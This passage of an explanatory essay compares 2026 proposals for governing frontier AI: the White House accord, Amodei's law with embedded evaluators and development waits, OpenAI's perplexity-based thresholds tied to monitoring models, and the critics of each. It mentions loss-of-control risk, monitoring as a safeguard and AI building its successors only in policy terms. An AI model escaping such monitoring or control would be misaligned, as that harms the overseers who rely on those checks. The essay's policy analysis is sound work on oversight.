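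None of this includes a safety threshold. A company could monitor a model perfectly, have the auditor confirm it, and then release the model at a risk level that another signatory would reject. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method either. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so a common threshold could emerge later.

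The accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". This is close to the view of Zuckerberg, who welcomed the accord as a significant positive step. The signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States was sticking with self-regulation for now.

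In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for the board committee to review compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines let outsiders see whether a company has done what it promised, but carry no penalty for missing them.

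### Amodei's proposed law

Anthropic has asked for binding rules. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which need government approval before they carry passengers. Under its proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. The same month, Anthropic (2026) published a framework under which developers would answer to an agency with authority to act on the test results.

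By September, Amodei (2026) was also arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the industry had to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI followed.

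His second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law for frontier developers only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases. The June proposal had covered only deployment. Under this law, an official could act before an incident like the one at Hugging Face, when the danger came from a model in an internal test.

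The law would also require every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, modeled on the examiners the US government keeps permanently inside the largest banks. Those examiners are public officials whom a bank cannot remove, so they have more reason to feel secure than evaluators who are there by invitation. thezvi thinks developers have fallen short of their promises on access partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could specify what evaluators may see and punish them for leaking it.

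The plan would also limit how quickly companies can use AI to build its successor. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is only 14 days. Amodei compares the proposed wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

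A waiting period, like the fourteen-day limit on embryo research, has the advantage that anyone can count the days without first estimating the chance of a disaster. Someone still has to decide whether a model is capable enough for the rule to apply, and inspectors would need the company's internal records to confirm that researchers had not used the model too early.

Finally, regulators would stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed a capability threshold unless its safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he doesn't say what the thresholds should be. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates models, but ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt it has enough expertise or money to examine the most complex ones. Congress would have to make sure such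 an agency had both before it could set thresholds with any confidence.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposes any exemption from liability for companies that comply. Both provisions make the proposal harder to dismiss as a way for Anthropic to protect itself, because a company that only wanted convenient rules would probably ask for one national standard and immunity for following it.

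### OpenAI's shared measure

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. It wants limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could change as safeguards improve. It also wants developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Anews quotes the company as saying it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. OpenAI called on other leading developers to make the same commitment.

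The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This is a sensible place to start because monitoring supports many other safeguards. It could also be demanding, since a strict version might have delayed OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, which OpenAI found harder to monitor than its predecessor.

To compare models, OpenAI would use perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki had suggested, together with other evaluations. To calculate it, a developer has the model read a passage and, at each point, give a probability to the word that actually comes next. Suppose that it gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying these gives 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely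 words. For n words the formula is:

Perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Better models have lower perplexity. Developers can calculate perplexity during training with little extra computation and can often predict it beforehand, so they would know roughly when to expect to reach a limit. Measuring it also doesn't require asking the model dangerous questions about viruses or computer networks.

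But perplexity has weaknesses as a safety threshold. Different models divide text into different pieces, so inspectors would have to adjust the scores before comparing them. A model trained on the test passages would score too well, so the passages would have to stay secret. Most importantly, a developer can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone would not detect this, which is presumably one reason OpenAI would combine it with other tests.

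OpenAI's proposal contains no number and names no one to enforce it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, called the OpenAI statement "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since people usually agree on a measure before they agree on a number. But if the industry can keep changing a limit without outside approval, the limit may never stop any developer.

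OpenAI holds that "society must answer" the final question, but society can only do so through an institution with the power to decide, such as a legislature or a regulator. Until such an institution decides, developers will answer it each time they train a more capable model.

| Plan | Who would set the threshold | Who would check it | What could follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority | The new body, starting from its founders' promises | Certified auditors, perhaps the body itself | Not decided |
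| White House Accord | Nobody yet; companies will discuss standards | An auditor that each company hires | Nothing specified |
| Amodei's proposed law | A qualified agency | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Regulators could block training, internal use or release |
| OpenAI's proposal | Developers by agreement, and ultimately "society" | Not named | Not specified |

### Who would write the rules

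Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that will hurt their rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that companies with large legal teams will write the rules and then "close the club behind them", in the words of Freedom Bunker. The steel pipe makers show that this worry is reasonable. Amodei's law would partly address it by exempting smaller companies, but a start-up that later grew into a frontier developer would have to meet standards that its older rivals had helped to write.

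Le Pogam also complains that Amodei has a plan to control AI but none to control the officials with power over it. This is not quite fair, because in June Amodei wanted to limit the government's power to four specific risks and to add protections against political favouritism. He did not explain in detail how they would work.

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), published on the conservative website Hot Air, argues that Anthropic, its investors and its allies control the organisations that would do the auditing. This overstates the case, because under Amodei's plan a government agency could do the testing. But the field of AI safety is small, and many of its researchers have worked together or depend on the same donors. A licensing body should require evaluators to disclose such ties and stop them from judging a company that funds them.

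Other critics think the plans are far too weak. thezvi points out that the major developers already test their models, and doubts that a legal duty to test and report would have much effect on a company determined to evade it. In his view, xAI or Meta could satisfy the wording of such a law without taking the risks seriously. The power to block a model would help only if officials were willing to use it against a company that insisted its reports were in order.

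The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who need to stop the car instead of slowing down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI starts to build its successors, Anthropic's models will need six more generations to reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months, which might be enough for a government to react.

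Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would instead ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would apply to every American developer, so none would fall behind another by obeying it. But officials would still have to define superintelligence precisely enough to recognise a forbidden training run before it finished. Like a capability threshold, a ban therefore needs inspectors and a way to measure capability.

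### Developers in other countries

Amodei, who worries that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, the United States could wait 90 days once and stay ahead, but several waits in a row could use up its lead unless China slowed down too. His plan therefore includes both talks with China and limits on its access to chips. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would separate his worry about China from his belief that companies can build AI safely.

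Twenty-one countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September. In November, Canada, France and four other countries signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The signatories promised to develop and follow common technical standards, and the companies also agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong.

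BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce these promises. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. If Anthropic or OpenAI held a model back to meet the new standards, Google and Meta would be free to release theirs.
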